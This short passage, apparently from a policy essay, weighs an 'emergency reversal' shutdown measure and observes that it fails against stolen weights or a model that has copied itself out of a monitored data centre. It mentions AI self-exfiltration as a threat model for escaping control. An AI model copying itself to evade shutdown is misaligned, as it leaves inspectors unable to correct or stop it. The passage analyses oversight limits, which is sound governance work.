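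Emergency reversal would work well against a licensed developer whose model was still in a monitored data centre. It would do little if someone had stolen the weights or the model had copied itself elsewhere. Inspectors could shut down the data centre within hours and still not know how many copies had left it.
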